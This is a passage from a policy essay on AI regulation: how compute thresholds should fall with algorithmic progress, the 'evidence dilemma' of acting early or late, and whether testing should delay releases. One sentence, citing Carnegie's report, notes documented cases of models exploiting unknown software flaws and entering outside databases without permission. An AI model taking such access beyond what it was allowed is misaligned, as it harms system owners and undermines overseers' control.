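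That formula keeps the workload constant but lets exempt models become more dangerous. If the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year, so does the threshold, while the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds. Relative to what that ability requires, an exempt model can then have 12 to 15 times as much compute as it could a year earlier. The rule makes sense only if last year's dangerous abilities stop being dangerous, for instance because defenders have caught up.

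Thresholds based on how recent a model's performance is have a related problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their one-year limit would cover very few systems if general test scores rose slowly and many if they rose fast. The number of regulated models would depend on the pace of progress, even if the danger from each one stayed the same.

A better formula lowers the threshold by an assumed rate of algorithmic progress and lets officials correct that rate as test results come in. The rate will be somewhat wrong, as the gap between the table's columns shows, but so is assuming no progress. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Lawmakers could apply the same idea by making a compute threshold drop each year unless an agency finds evidence against the reduction. No schedule would have allowed for the jump from DeepSeek's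 V3 to R1, so officials also need the power to designate a single model immediately when such a jump occurs.

### Acting on thin evidence or acting late

All these designs require lawmakers to act before they know much about the danger. Bommasani and colleagues quote the first edition of the international report, from January 2025, on this "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared "if sudden leaps in AI capabilities, and their associated risks, occur". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states the same dilemma without relying on leaps. Capabilities improve quickly, evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, and rules adopted too soon may entrench measures that don't work.

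There is a serious case for waiting. The 10^26 threshold supports part of the case, because lawmakers were still copying the number after reasoning models had changed how AI progresses, and a later rule might have used a better measure. Transformer, arguing for if-then commitments soon after Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help amateurs design biological weapons or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. A government that regulates such dangers in advance imposes definite burdens to prevent harm that might not occur.

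Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn before regulating further. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a plan to start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation without halting development of a valuable technology. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues take a similar view, but add that some once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission.

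How long a government can safely wait depends on the shape of progress, but even gradual growth leaves less time than it seems. Transformer warned that legislation might take 24 months after a model crossed a danger line. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, models go from 10% to 90% success in 24 months on the gradual curve and in about two and a half months on the steep one. In both cases, a government that waits for the first clear sign before it starts writing a law will act too late.

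Waiting to impose expensive safeguards is more reasonable if the law already requires reports and tests. Even a sceptic should want a low threshold for reports and tests, because exempt models add nothing to the evidence the sceptic wants to see. In 2026, California's threshold exempted most new Claude models, even though they offered some of the best available evidence on how fast capabilities were rising. The sceptic can fairly reply that legislators may later attach heavier duties to the same low threshold. Lawmakers can limit that risk by setting separate thresholds for reports and safeguards in the original law.

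The harder disagreement is over what should follow a bad test result. Transformer argued that the law should hold companies to their own if-then commitments, because nobody knew enough to fix the details in a statute. That leaves each company to judge its own results while its competitors are releasing models. A law could do better without specifying every safeguard, by requiring the company to delay release for a few weeks while an outside evaluator examines the model. The company would lose those weeks if the alarm were false, but if the ability has jumped, the delay may be the only time anyone has to prepare.
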